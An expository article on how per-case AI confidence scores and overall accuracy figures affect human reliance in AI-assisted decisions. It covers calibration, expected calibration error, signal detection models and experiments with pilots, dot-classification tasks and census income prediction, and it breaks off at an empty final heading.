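# Per-case confidence scores and overall accuracy figures in AI-assisted decisions

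## Two ways of telling people how good an AI is

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer model recommends an answer and a person decides whether to accept it. For example, doctors use software that suggests diagnoses, and bank staff use software that predicts whether a borrower will repay. Because these models are sometimes wrong, the person needs some idea of how far to rely on them. Developers can provide the model's overall accuracy, a confidence score for each case, or both. Per-case scores seem more useful because they could allow selective reliance, in which people follow the model where it is reliable and use their own judgment elsewhere. Whether the scores lead people to do this is an empirical question.

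A user might have to judge from a census record whether a married man of 50 who works 40 hours a week in an executive or managerial job earns more than $50,000 a year. The model predicts that he does. Under the prediction, the user might read either "this model is right 75% of the time" or "the model is 92% sure about this person". The accuracy figure is the same for every record, while the confidence score varies from record to record.

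### Where the figures come from

Overall accuracy is the share of all cases in which the model is correct. Developers estimate it by holding back some records whose true answers they know, running the model on them and counting the correct results. Any accuracy figure given to users is called the stated accuracy. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) told participants that they had evaluated a model "on a large data set of speed dating participants" and gave the percentage it got right. Users who work through some cases with the model and then learn the results also have an observed accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on those cases. This figure is often based on very few cases. A model that is right 75% of the time will get between 11 and 18 cases right in about 96% of runs of twenty, so two users of the same model can see observed accuracies of 55% and 90%.

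An accuracy figure also depends on the mix of cases. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) used the census task with a model that scored 84% on test data but 75% on the cases participants saw. They had picked equal numbers of cases from five confidence bands between 50% and 100%, which made difficult records more common than they are in the census.

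A confidence score is the AI's stated probability, or verbal rating, that its answer to this particular case is correct. A classifier, meaning a program that sorts cases into categories, produces one as a by-product of its prediction. It turns the record into a raw number z, the logit, and a function called the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), converts z into a probability. If z is 2.44, the probability of a high income is 0.92, and the model predicts a high income with 92% confidence. If z is −2.44, the probability is 0.08, and the model predicts a low income, again with 92% confidence. With two possible answers the score cannot fall below 50%, because the model would then give the other answer. (Language models can also state their confidence in words, which raises problems of its own.)

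Because a probability about one person is hard to picture, Zhang and colleagues showed the confidence score as a frequency, telling people how many times out of ten the model is correct "on individuals similar to this one".

### Calibration and discrimination

An AI's confidence scores are calibrated when they match how often its answers are correct, so answers scored 80% should be correct 80% of the time. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write this condition as P(answer correct | score = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1. Scores are overconfident if they are higher on average than the AI's real accuracy, and underconfident if they are lower.

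Discrimination is the degree to which scores are higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. A common measure is the C-statistic, also called the area under the ROC curve or AUC. It is the share of all possible pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer has the higher score, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means no better than chance. In medical prediction, as *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* explains, each pair consists of a patient who had the outcome and one who did not.

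An invented example shows how the two properties differ. A model answers twenty cases, ten easy and ten hard. It gets nine of the easy cases and six of the hard ones right, so its overall accuracy is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Here are four scores that could accompany the same twenty answers.

| Score | On the easy cases (9 of 10 correct) | On the hard cases (6 of 10 correct) | Expected calibration error | C-statistic |
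|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Calibrated and informative | 90% | 60% | 0 | 0.70 |
| Overconfident | 99% | 80% | 0.145 | 0.70 |
| Reversed | 60% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A constant score that always equals the overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the user choose which answers to trust. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) uses the same example to separate calibration from accuracy. Constant scores turn up in practice too. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) ranked 21 classifiers on a measure of calibration error, and a dummy model that ignores the case and always outputs the base rate had the best average rank. On log-loss, a measure that also rewards discrimination, the dummy beat only the weakest models.

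Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the usual summary of miscalibration. It sorts the answers into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of correct answers there:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − average scoreₘ|

The sum runs over the bins, nₘ is the number of cases in bin m, and n is the total number of cases. For the overconfident score, half the cases have a gap of 0.99 − 0.90 = 0.09 and the other half have a gap of 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.145. The formula takes absolute values, so the ECE does not show whether the scores were too high or too low.

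The choice of bins also affects the ECE. If all twenty cases with the reversed score go into a single bin, the average score and the accuracy are both 75%, and the ECE drops from 0.30 to zero. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that, sampling noise aside, binning can understate the true error but never overstate it. In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) prefer to compare methods with proper scoring rules, which are penalties that are lowest on average when the stated probability is the true one. One such rule is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between score and outcome. It is 0.188 for the constant score in the table and 0.165 for the calibrated and informative one, a difference that ECE does not show.

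Discrimination is also separate from overall accuracy. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) simulated an AI that was right in only 50% of cases, but an ideal observer could judge from its confidence score alone, with 97% accuracy, whether an answer was correct. The reversed score in the table is badly misleading to someone who takes it at face value, but it is exactly as informative as the calibrated score to someone who knows it is reversed.

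Good discrimination does not make up for bad calibration when people act on the number itself. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe two models for predicting ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease that were compared on two million British patients. Their discrimination was almost the same, with AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776, but the second model overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, the well-calibrated model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and the other would select 206.

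### Why raw scores go wrong, and recalibration

Overconfidence comes partly from training. Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer image classifier with a 110-layer one. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the large network was more accurate but had an average confidence well above its accuracy. Training lowers a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. Once a large network classifies nearly every training example correctly, training can still lower the penalty by raising these probabilities. Raising the probability from 0.90 to 0.99, for instance, cuts the penalty on an example from about 0.105 to 0.010. The resulting near-certainty carries over to new cases, where the network is right less often. In one of their training runs, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the penalty on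 those images rose.

Not all neural networks since 2017 have been overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer families of image models were accurate and well calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found later models whose confidence scores were too low. One of these, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of test images correctly and had an ECE of 0.094.

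A model can also be well calibrated when it is developed and lose its calibration in use. For example, Van Calster and colleagues note that a model developed where a disease is common will tend to overestimate risk where the disease is rarer.

Recalibration adjusts the scores after training without changing the model. In Platt scaling, the developer takes a set of held-out cases with known answers and fits two numbers, a and b, so that σ(az + b) matches the results as well as possible. For the overconfident score in the table, a ≈ 0.56 and b ≈ −0.37, which turns 99% into 90% and 80% into 60%. The ECE falls to zero, but the C-statistic stays at 0.70 because the formula keeps the scores in the same order as long as a is positive. No such formula can make the constant score distinguish between cases, because every case would still get the same score. Temperature scaling is a simpler variant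 that divides z by a single fitted number.

How well this works depends on the model and the data. In tests by Hekler and colleagues, temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 but worsened another model's calibration on heavily corrupted images. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of models that predict which telephone customers will leave, reports that Platt scaling halved the ECE of the worst-calibrated models and slightly harmed one that was already well calibrated. In the larger comparison by Manokhin and Grønhaug, Platt scaling improved log-loss in 49.8% of instances, while accuracy and AUC barely changed. A developer who recalibrates a model therefore has to check the result on cases like the ones users will meet.

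### Measuring what people do with the figures

In most experiments, participants answer alone, see the AI's answer, and then give a final answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. Without the initial answer, researchers can't tell whether a participant followed the AI or would have given the same answer anyway.

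The agreement rate is the share of all cases in which the final answer matches the AI's. It is high whenever the person and the AI would have given the same answers anyway, so many researchers prefer the switch rate, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. Overreliance means accepting the AI's wrong answers, and underreliance means rejecting its correct ones. Final accuracy is the share of final answers that are correct. Self-reported trust comes from a questionnaire. Rechkemmer and Yin asked for a rating from 1 to 10 at the end of the experiment, and Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, asked for one from 0 to 10 after every case.

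Another invented example shows how these measures can diverge. A person and an AI each answer 100 questions with two options. They agree on 60, of which 47 are correct, and the person leaves those answers as they are. On the other 40 they disagree, and the AI is right on 28 and the person on 12. Alone, the AI scores 75% and the person 59%. The table shows four ways of handling the 40 disagreements, and its figures for over- and underreliance cover only those cases.

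| Behavior | Switches when AI is right (of 28) | Switches when AI is wrong (of 12) | Switch rate | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches half the time | 14 | 6 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| Trusts the AI more | 21 | 9 | 75% | 25% | 75% | 71% |
| Relies selectively | 18 | 2 | 50% | 36% | 17% | 75% |
| Always switches | 28 | 12 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 75% |

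The person who trusts the AI more has a higher switch rate and a higher final accuracy than the one who switches half the time. Neither can tell good advice from bad, since each switches just as often when the AI is wrong as when it is right. Their accuracy improves only because the AI is more accurate than they are. The selective person has the same switch rate as the person in the top row, but follows the AI far more often when it is right (64% of the time) than when it is wrong (17%). Final accuracy alone would not show this selectivity, because always switching also produces 75%.

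*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability of following the AI and treats the ability to tell cases apart as a separate quantity.

Studies count overreliance in different ways, which makes their percentages hard to compare. The table uses Srinivasan and Thomason's method, which gives 50% for the person who switches half the time. Raees and Papangelis list a formula that divides by all 40 disagreements, which gives 15% for the same behavior. Other researchers also count cases where the person and the AI made the same mistake from the start. By that count, the person accepted 19 of the AI's 25 wrong answers, or 76%. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) points out a drawback of this last measure, which is that it depends heavily on how good people are at the task unaided.

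Self-reported trust is an even less direct measure of selective reliance. Zhang and colleagues distinguish raising trust from calibrating it case by case, and note that a high accuracy figure can raise trust without helping people spot the AI's errors. Srinivasan and Thomason's data fit that distinction. They followed users through 30 cases each and found that higher trust went with more switching, less underreliance and more overreliance. Doctors in their study accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, against 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, against 40% otherwise. These are correlations, since the researchers did not assign the doctors their level of trust. If trust did cause these differences, a display that only raised trust would lead doctors to accept more correct diagnoses but also more wrong ones.

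## What a confidence score can add, and how much of it people use

The AI in the earlier example is right on 90% of the cases that are easy for it and 60% of the cases that are hard for it. The two kinds are equally common, so its overall accuracy is 75%. It now works with a person who is right 70% of the time on both kinds. On each case, the person can follow the AI or override it with their own answer.

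### Following and overriding

A person who knows only the AI's overall accuracy has no reason to treat one case differently from another. They would be right 75% of the time if they always followed the AI and 70% of the time if they always overrode it. Following it in some cases and overriding it in others, without regard to the case, would give a result in between, so their best policy is to follow the AI every time.

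Calibrated confidence scores allow a better policy. A person who is right 70% of the time follows the AI when its score is 90% and uses their own answer when its score is 60%. Each score occurs in half the cases, so the final accuracy is 80%, the average of 90% and 70%.

The table shows this result next to several variants. In each row the person takes the scores at face value.

| Person's accuracy | Scores on easy / hard cases | What the person does | Final accuracy | Best result with the accuracy figure alone |
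|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% / 60% | Overrides on hard cases | 80% | 75% |
| 70% on easy cases, 55% on hard | 90% / 60% | Always follows | 75% | 75% |
| 70% | 90% or 60% at random | Overrides on a random half | 72.5% | 75% |
| 70% | 65% / 55% | Always overrides | 70% | 75% |
| 78% | 90% / 60% | Overrides on hard cases | 84% | 78% |
| 78% | 95% / 80% | Always follows | 75% | 78% |

The score in the second row is sound, but it changes no decision because the AI is more accurate than the person even on its hard cases, at 60% against 55%. With random scores, the person overrides the AI on a random half of the cases and ends up midway between 75% and 70%. The underconfident scores in the fourth row put the cases in the right order, but both are below 70%, so the person never follows the AI. In the last row both scores are above 78%, so the person follows an AI that is less accurate than they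 are and does three points worse than they would have done alone.

A general formula covers the rows with calibrated scores. Divide the cases into groups by score. In group i, let aᵢ be the AI's accuracy, hᵢ the person's accuracy, and wᵢ the group's share of all cases. Without a score, the best possible result is the larger of Σ wᵢaᵢ and Σ wᵢhᵢ. With a score, the person can choose the better of the two in each group, which gives Σ wᵢ max(aᵢ, hᵢ). The difference between the two results is

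gain = min( Σ wᵢ max(aᵢ − hᵢ, 0), Σ wᵢ max(hᵢ − aᵢ, 0) )

The formula adds up the AI's lead on the cases where the AI is better, does the same for the person, and takes the smaller total. In the first row, the AI leads by 20 points on half the cases, which is 10 points overall. The person leads by 10 points on the other half, which is 5 points overall, so the gain is 5 points.

The gain is zero if the person or the AI is at least as accurate as the other in every group. For a person who is equally accurate on both halves, this AI's scores help only if that person's accuracy is between 60% and 90%. The gain is largest at 75%, the AI's own overall accuracy, where the scores raise final accuracy to 82.5%. At 65% or 85%, the gain is 2.5 points.

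A wrong confidence score leads to worse decisions only when the score and the AI's true accuracy are on opposite sides of the person's own accuracy. Scores of 95% and 65% are overconfident, but a person who is right 70% of the time makes the same choices with them as with calibrated scores. With scores of 95% and 80%, the same person loses the whole five-point gain, because they now follow the AI on its hard cases too. The expected calibration error doesn't show which of these will happen, because it is calculated without the user's accuracy.

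Someone who has both figures can run a rough check by comparing the average confidence score with the stated accuracy, here 75%. The underconfident scores average 60% and the overconfident ones 87.5%, so both fail the check. The random scores would pass because they average exactly 75%.

### What the person has to know

In the follow-or-override example, the person is better than the AI on some cases. If the person has nothing to add and the decision depends only on a calibrated score, the best rule is a simple cut-off, as Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) note in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*. A doctor, for instance, treats the patient only if the probability of disease is above a certain value, which depends on how bad a missed disease is compared with a needless treatment. If a missed disease is four times as bad, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If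 the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 50%.

When an AI chooses between two answers, its confidence in the one it picks is never below 50%. A person with no knowledge of their own should therefore follow the AI in every case if both mistakes are equally bad. If one mistake is worse than the other, the score can be a reason to go against the AI. For example, if the AI predicts "no disease" with 75% confidence, the probability of disease is 25%, so a doctor who treats whenever that probability is above 20% should treat the patient.

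When all errors are equally bad, then, the score is useful only if the person has complementary knowledge, which makes them right on cases the AI gets wrong. The model by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez includes facts that only the decision-maker sees, for example, something a doctor might learn from talking to a patient that isn't in the record.

Complementary knowledge isn't always enough for a score to help. For example, the AI might get 60 of 100 hard cases right, while the person from the second row is right 55% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the person is right on 22 of the 40 cases the AI gets wrong, but wrong on 27 of the 60 it gets right, so overriding the AI on all 100 loses a net five correct answers. The score marks all 100 cases as doubtful but doesn't show which 22 to override. To find those, the person needs some sense of how sure they are of their own answer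 in each case. A person who could pick them out perfectly would get 82 cases right.

At the other extreme, all 55 of the person's correct answers could be on cases that the AI also gets right. The person would then gain nothing by overriding the AI, however good the score. Zhang and colleagues suggested this kind of overlap as one reason why scores changed reliance in their income-prediction task without improving final accuracy.

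### The ideal combination of two judgments

Either following or overriding the AI is a crude way to use its confidence score, because the person uses only one of the two judgments each time. It is better to weigh the strength of the AI's evidence against the strength of one's own in every case. Researchers can use signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under noise, to estimate how much this could help.

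The theory measures how well someone tells two kinds of case apart by a number called sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"). Suppose the task is to decide whether an image is mostly orange or mostly blue. The hit rate is the share of orange images that a person calls orange, and the false alarm rate is the share of blue images that they call orange. Sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

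where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A d′ of 0 means guessing. For someone who leans towards neither color, accuracy is Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A d′ of 3 therefore corresponds to an accuracy of 93%, and a d′ of 1.48 to an accuracy of 77%.

To see how two judgments combine, suppose that person and AI each receive a piece of evidence, x, about every image. It varies around +d′/2 for orange images and −d′/2 for blue ones, with a standard deviation of 1. If the two colors are equally common, the log odds in favor of orange are d′ × x. When the two pieces of evidence are independent, their log odds can simply be added:

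L = d′(person) × x(person) + d′(AI) × x(AI)

The better judge's evidence thus counts for more, in proportion to its sensitivity. The sum L averages plus or minus half of (d′(person)² + d′(AI)²), and its standard deviation is the square root of the same quantity. Dividing the distance between the two averages by the standard deviation gives the sensitivity of the team:

d′(team) = √( d′(person)² + d′(AI)² )

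For an aid that is 93% accurate and a person who is 77% accurate, this is √(9 + 2.18) = 3.34, or an accuracy of about 95%. So even a much weaker partner can add something. The exact weights are not critical, since weighting both judgments equally would still give 94%.

A person can gain less from an aid that gives only a yes-or-no answer. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a study of diagnostic aids, sets out the best strategy for this case. When an aid that is 93% accurate answers "orange", the odds are 14 to 1 in favor of orange, so the person should answer "blue" only if their own evidence for blue is stronger than 14 to 1. A person who is 77% accurate will have evidence this strong on about 15% of the aid's mistakes. This strategy gives an accuracy of just under 94%, compared with 95% with a graded score. For two partners who are both 77% accurate, the figures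 are 83% and 85%. In both examples, an ideal user gains only one or two percentage points from the graded score.

Independence matters a great deal here. If the noise in the two judgments is correlated, because the same images mislead both the person and the AI, the team's sensitivity becomes

d′(team) = √( (d′(person)² + d′(AI)² − 2ρ d′(person) d′(AI)) / (1 − ρ²) )

where ρ is the correlation. With ρ at 0.3, the accuracy of the 93% and 77% pair falls from 95% to just under 94%. At 0.49, the ratio of their sensitivities, the person adds nothing to the AI's judgment. The mathematics makes the same point as the hard cases above, that what counts is how far the person's mistakes differ from the AI's.

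### Classifying dots with a 93% reliable aid

In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) measured how close people come to the ideal. Students at Flinders University in Australia sorted images of random blue and orange dots by dominant color. In a mostly blue image, each pixel had a 52% chance of being blue. After practice, each student judged 100 images alone and 100 with an automated aid, and learned after each image whether the answer was right.

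In all three experiments, the instructions said that the aid was correct 93% of the time. The first experiment, with 40 participants, also showed a numerical rating with each of the aid's answers, as in "Aid judges: Orange 2.14". Higher ratings meant the answer was more likely to be correct. The second, with 37 new participants, gave the stated accuracy but no ratings. The third, with 36, restored the ratings and added points for right answers and deductions for wrong ones.

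The "aid" was a random number generator with a d′ of 3. It drew its evidence from a normal distribution centered on the correct color, without using the image itself, so its mistakes were unrelated to the participants' own. These conditions favor combining judgments. The rating was also informative, since the distribution implies that ratings below 0.5 would accompany only 14% of the aid's answers but two-thirds of its mistakes.

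All three groups did better with the aid than without it. Sensitivity rose by 0.48 in the first experiment, 0.55 in the second and 0.58 in the third. But participants with the rating did no better than those without it, and all three groups fell far short of the ideal. Their average hit and false alarm rates imply that they were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid, which is less often than if they had copied the aid's answer every time.

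Bartlett and McCarley described the shortfall by calculating how well each participant would have done under seven fixed strategies. The table gives predicted minus observed sensitivity over all three experiments, so a positive number means people did worse than the strategy would have done.

| Strategy | How the team reaches its answer | Predicted minus observed d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Average the two graded judgments, weighted by sensitivity | 1.00 |
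| Uniform weighting | Average them with equal weights | 0.92 |
| Optimal contingent criterion | Ignore the rating, but demand strong evidence before contradicting the aid | 0.69 |
| No/no | Answer "blue" only if person and aid both judge the image blue | 0.46 |
| Best decides | Leave every case to whichever of the two is more accurate | 0.29 |
| Probability matching | Give the aid's answer 93% of the time and one's own answer otherwise | 0.11 |
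| Coin flip | Settle disagreements at random | −0.27 |

Of the strategies compared, people outperformed only the coin flip. Probability matching came closest to their results, but they do not seem to have used it, because they leaned towards the aid's answer much less than that strategy predicts. Bartlett and McCarley found two other descriptions that fitted about equally well. In the first, people shift towards the aid's answer, but only about half as far as they should. In the second, each person defers to the aid at a fixed rate, and these rates are spread evenly from never to always. The researchers prefer the first, partly because it seems unlikely that people have no common tendency. The first also fits earlier findings that people adjust too little to changes in odds and payoffs.

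Comparing the first two experiments gives a 95% interval of −0.41 to 0.27 for the benefit of the rating. If everyone had used the aid ideally, the benefit would have been about 0.31, the difference between optimal weighting and the optimal contingent criterion. The interval narrowly excludes a benefit of that size but is consistent with a smaller one. The comparison is also weaker evidence than a randomized one, because the two groups came from separate experiments.

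However, these participants were far from ideal users, and the rating could have helped them much more than it would help an ideal one. Bartlett and McCarley suggest accepting the aid's answer when the rating is high and using one's own when it is low. With a cut-off of 0.5, a person who is 84% accurate alone would reach more than 95% by this rule, close to the ideal of 96%. The rule requires no averaging or knowledge of statistics beyond the cut-off, and participants might have worked out a suitable cut-off from the feedback they received after every image. An improvement from 90% to 95% would have been obvious in the data.

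### Changing the format, the task and the aid

One possible explanation is that participants did not know how to interpret a rating such as 2.14. The number has no natural scale, and they learned only that higher was better. For this aid, a rating of 2.14 means odds of about 600 to 1 that the answer is correct, while 0.3 means about 2.5 to 1. Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, therefore tried other formats with the same dot task and another 93% reliable aid. Their first two experiments compared the raw value with a likelihood ratio and a confidence rating. A third expressed confidence in words, either alone or with a visual display.

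In principle, these formats carry much the same information. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) gives "39:1" as an example of the likelihood ratio and describes the confidence rating as a percentage. If the two colors are equally likely, odds of 39 to 1 equal 97.5% confidence and, with the 2017 aid, would correspond to a raw rating of about 1.22. Only the percentage can be read without conversion. Yet performance was similar in every format and matched some of the least efficient strategies, which counts against the idea that an unfamiliar scale was the main obstacle.

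Bartlett and McCarley concluded from the 2017 results that participants probably disregarded the ratings, perhaps to save effort. But they inferred this from overall sensitivity and did not compare how often people followed high and low ratings. Tatasciore and colleagues made that kind of comparison in a different task, in which 131 students chose between uncrewed vehicles for a mission. Participants rejected more of both the system's wrong advice and its correct advice when it was "somewhat" confident than when it was "highly" confident. They had clearly noticed the score, but it had no overall effect on their accuracy. A lack of overall benefit is therefore weak evidence that people ignored a score.

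People also underuse aids that give no score. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation Aided Performance* found that people doing a simulated baggage search with a 93% reliable yes-or-no aid performed most like someone who defers to the aid half the time, which is worse than in the dot task. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that participants in a face-matching experiment were less accurate on average with an algorithm's help than the algorithm was alone. Those who said they trusted the algorithm improved more, but they also seemed more likely to accept its mistakes.

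The shortfall grows as the aid gets better. Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave people aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. Only the two better aids improved performance, yet people came closest to the ideal with the 60% aid, because it had little to add. By the formula for ideal combination, a person who is 77% accurate alone could reach only about 78% with a 60% aid, so ignoring it loses almost no accuracy. With a 96% aid the same person could reach 97%, so the same reluctance to use the aid loses much more.

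*Leaving money on the table* (2025) found the same pattern with 127 participants. Their use of the aid was furthest from optimal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. People apparently don't increase their reliance enough when they have more reason to do so. For users like these, a calibrated score would have to overcome a general reluctance to follow good advice before it could make them more selective.

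### Advice compared with independent judgments

Judging dot images is an artificial task, but people respond to AI advice similarly in other tasks. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed ten datasets with 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer and bowel lesions, spotting deepfakes and false headlines, classifying reviews, and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. On average, the AI was right in 77% of cases.

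The researchers compared AI advice with a procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without seeing the AI's answer, and that judgment is final. The researchers simulated this procedure by pairing the recorded answers of people who had worked without AI advice.

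The confirmation tree was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. The pooled difference was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval from 3.73 to 5.27. It comes from the cases where person and AI disagree, which made up about a third of the total:

| When the first person and the AI disagree | AI is right (21% of all cases) | AI is wrong (13% of all cases) |
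|---|---|---|
| People with AI advice | Adopt the AI's answer 34% of the time | Keep their own answer 80% of the time |
| Independent second person | Gives the AI's answer 71% of the time | Rejects the AI's answer 47% of the time |

People who received AI advice mostly kept their first answer. This protected them from the AI's mistakes, but the AI was right more often than wrong when they disagreed with it. The 34% and 80% are partly estimates because, in four of the ten datasets, different people worked with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues had to infer changes of mind from the difference between the groups.

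Berger and colleagues treat advice-taking as a signal detection task in which the "signal" is correct advice. The hit rate is the share of correct opposing advice that a person adopts, and the false alarm rate is the share of wrong opposing advice they adopt. The averages in the table give a d′ of about 0.43 for people with advice and 0.48 for the independent second person. By this rough calculation, the second person is hardly better at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and differs mainly in agreeing with the AI more often. In 100 average cases, people with advice get between 17 and 18 of the 34 disagreements right, and the confirmation tree gets 21, the same as always taking the AI's answer.

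The same framework can be applied to the AI and the person from the start of the section. If p is the person's accuracy, q the AI's accuracy, H the hit rate and F the false alarm rate, accuracy with advice is

pq + p(1 − q)(1 − F) + (1 − p)qH

The first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right. The second covers wrong advice that the person rejects, and the third covers correct advice that the person adopts. If the person is 70% accurate and the AI is 75% accurate, a hit rate of 34% and a false alarm rate of 20% give a final accuracy of 74%. Always following the AI would give 75%, and the follow-or-override policy with calibrated scores would give 80%.

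The confirmation tree with two such people would reach 80.5% without any confidence scores, about as much as with calibrated scores. This figure assumes that the two people and the AI make unrelated mistakes. In the real datasets, the second person rejected the AI's wrong answers less than half the time, which suggests that the same cases were often difficult for both people and the AI.

The extra accuracy also required a second person for 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, while the comparison group had one person per case. A comparison with two people who both receive AI advice would show how much of the improvement comes from the second person and how much from keeping the judgments independent.

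The reanalysis also does not isolate the effect of a confidence score. In some of the datasets people saw only the AI's answer, and in others they also saw its confidence or a probability. The AI was unsure about 65% of the true headlines. Berger and colleagues followed the original study in counting "unsure" as a wrong answer, which removes the kind of information a low confidence score would provide.

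Still, measuring selectivity separately from general willingness to follow advice helps to show where a score might be useful. In the hotel-review task, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87% of the time when judging whether a review was genuine. People could have matched the confirmation tree just by following the AI more often, which a stated accuracy figure might encourage. In the book-review task, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84% of the time, so following the AI more often would not have been enough, and people would have had to become much better at recognizing which of its answers were correct. A confidence score is meant to help with that, but participants in the book-review task already had one for every review.

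## Experiments that add a confidence score

Everyone in the book-review task saw a confidence score, so the results cannot show how much the score contributed. Measuring its effect requires two groups that use the same AI, only one of which sees scores. If the group without scores doesn't know how accurate the AI is, seeing scores may change the other group's behavior just by revealing that the AI can be wrong. If both groups already know the AI's overall accuracy, any difference between them comes from having a separate figure for each case.

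### Pilots with an icing aid

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a flight simulator, with a neural network that helped them detect ice and respond to it. Ice can make an aircraft stall, which means that its wings no longer produce enough lift. The researchers told one group of 15 pilots only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other 15 saw a confidence score that changed with the situation.

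*Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* (Price, 2012), a doctoral dissertation on confidence displays, reports that the stated accuracy was 70% and that the updated display was a line graph of the aid's confidence on the current trial and the four before it.

The pilots who saw the scores had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. According to Price, the accuracy-only group made twice as many errors on the main task. They also more often followed the aid when they should not have, especially when the workload was high.

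The pilots who saw confidence scores also gave better estimates of the aid's accuracy at the end, although the researchers had told only the other group the correct figure. The pilots who were told the figure evidently still formed their own, less accurate impression of the aid.

A pilot who trusted the aid less would also follow wrong advice less often, so fewer errors alone would not prove selective reliance. But Price describes pilots who saw scores rejecting wrong advice after checking a panel of additional information, which sounds more like selectivity than general distrust. It is harder to say which part of the display helped, because these pilots saw the current score and its recent history together, and no third group saw the current score alone.

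The experiment also leaves open whether the display distracted the pilots. They had to watch for an equipment failure that occurred once per session, and everyone in both groups missed it. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the scores added no burden. Price objects that when nobody notices the failure, the result can't show which display demands more attention.

### Income predictions with and without a score

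Every case in the census task that Zhang and colleagues designed has a correct answer, unlike the simulator encounters, in which different combinations of controls could keep the aircraft safe. This makes it possible to trace where a score changes decisions. The team recruited 72 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each participant made 40 income predictions, eight from each of the five confidence bands, and earned five cents for a correct final answer and lost two for a wrong one.

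Zhang and colleagues wanted participants whose accuracy was close to the AI's, because people who are far less accurate than an AI do better whenever they follow it more often. To narrow the gap, the researchers gave participants 20 practice cases and a column of statistics showing, for each attribute, how many out of ten people with that attribute earned more than $50,000. For executives and managers, for example, the number was five. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the AI.

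The experiment varied three factors, giving eight conditions of nine participants each. Half the participants saw the AI's confidence score. Half saw the AI's prediction before giving a final answer, while the others had to decide whether to hand the case over to the AI without seeing its prediction. Half worked with an AI that lacked information about marital status, which the participants could see.

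All 72 participants also had information about accuracy. After the practice cases, the researchers told each of them how often they and the AI had been right on the last ten. During the main task, participants learned after every case whether they and the AI had been correct. The experiment therefore compares accuracy information alone with accuracy information plus a confidence score, although the accuracy figure was rough because it came from only ten cases.

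People relied on the AI more selectively when they saw the scores. Without the scores, the switch rate did not vary significantly between the confidence bands, so people had not worked out which cases the AI was likely to get wrong. With them, people switched to the AI's answer clearly more often when its confidence was above 80%. The rate differed little between 50% and 80%, although people seemed to switch slightly less below 60%. The pattern was the same for people who could not see the AI's prediction.

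Part of the increase at the top may come from rounding. Participants saw the score rounded to a whole number out of ten, so a confidence of 96% became "10 times out of 10", which looks like certainty.

Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in final accuracy between people who saw confidence scores and people who did not. They had expected people and AI together to do better than the AI alone when its confidence was low, but this did not happen. Instead of a score, nine other participants saw a chart of how much each attribute had contributed to the AI's prediction. Unlike the scores, the chart did not make their reliance on the AI more selective.

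### Why more selective reliance did not improve decisions

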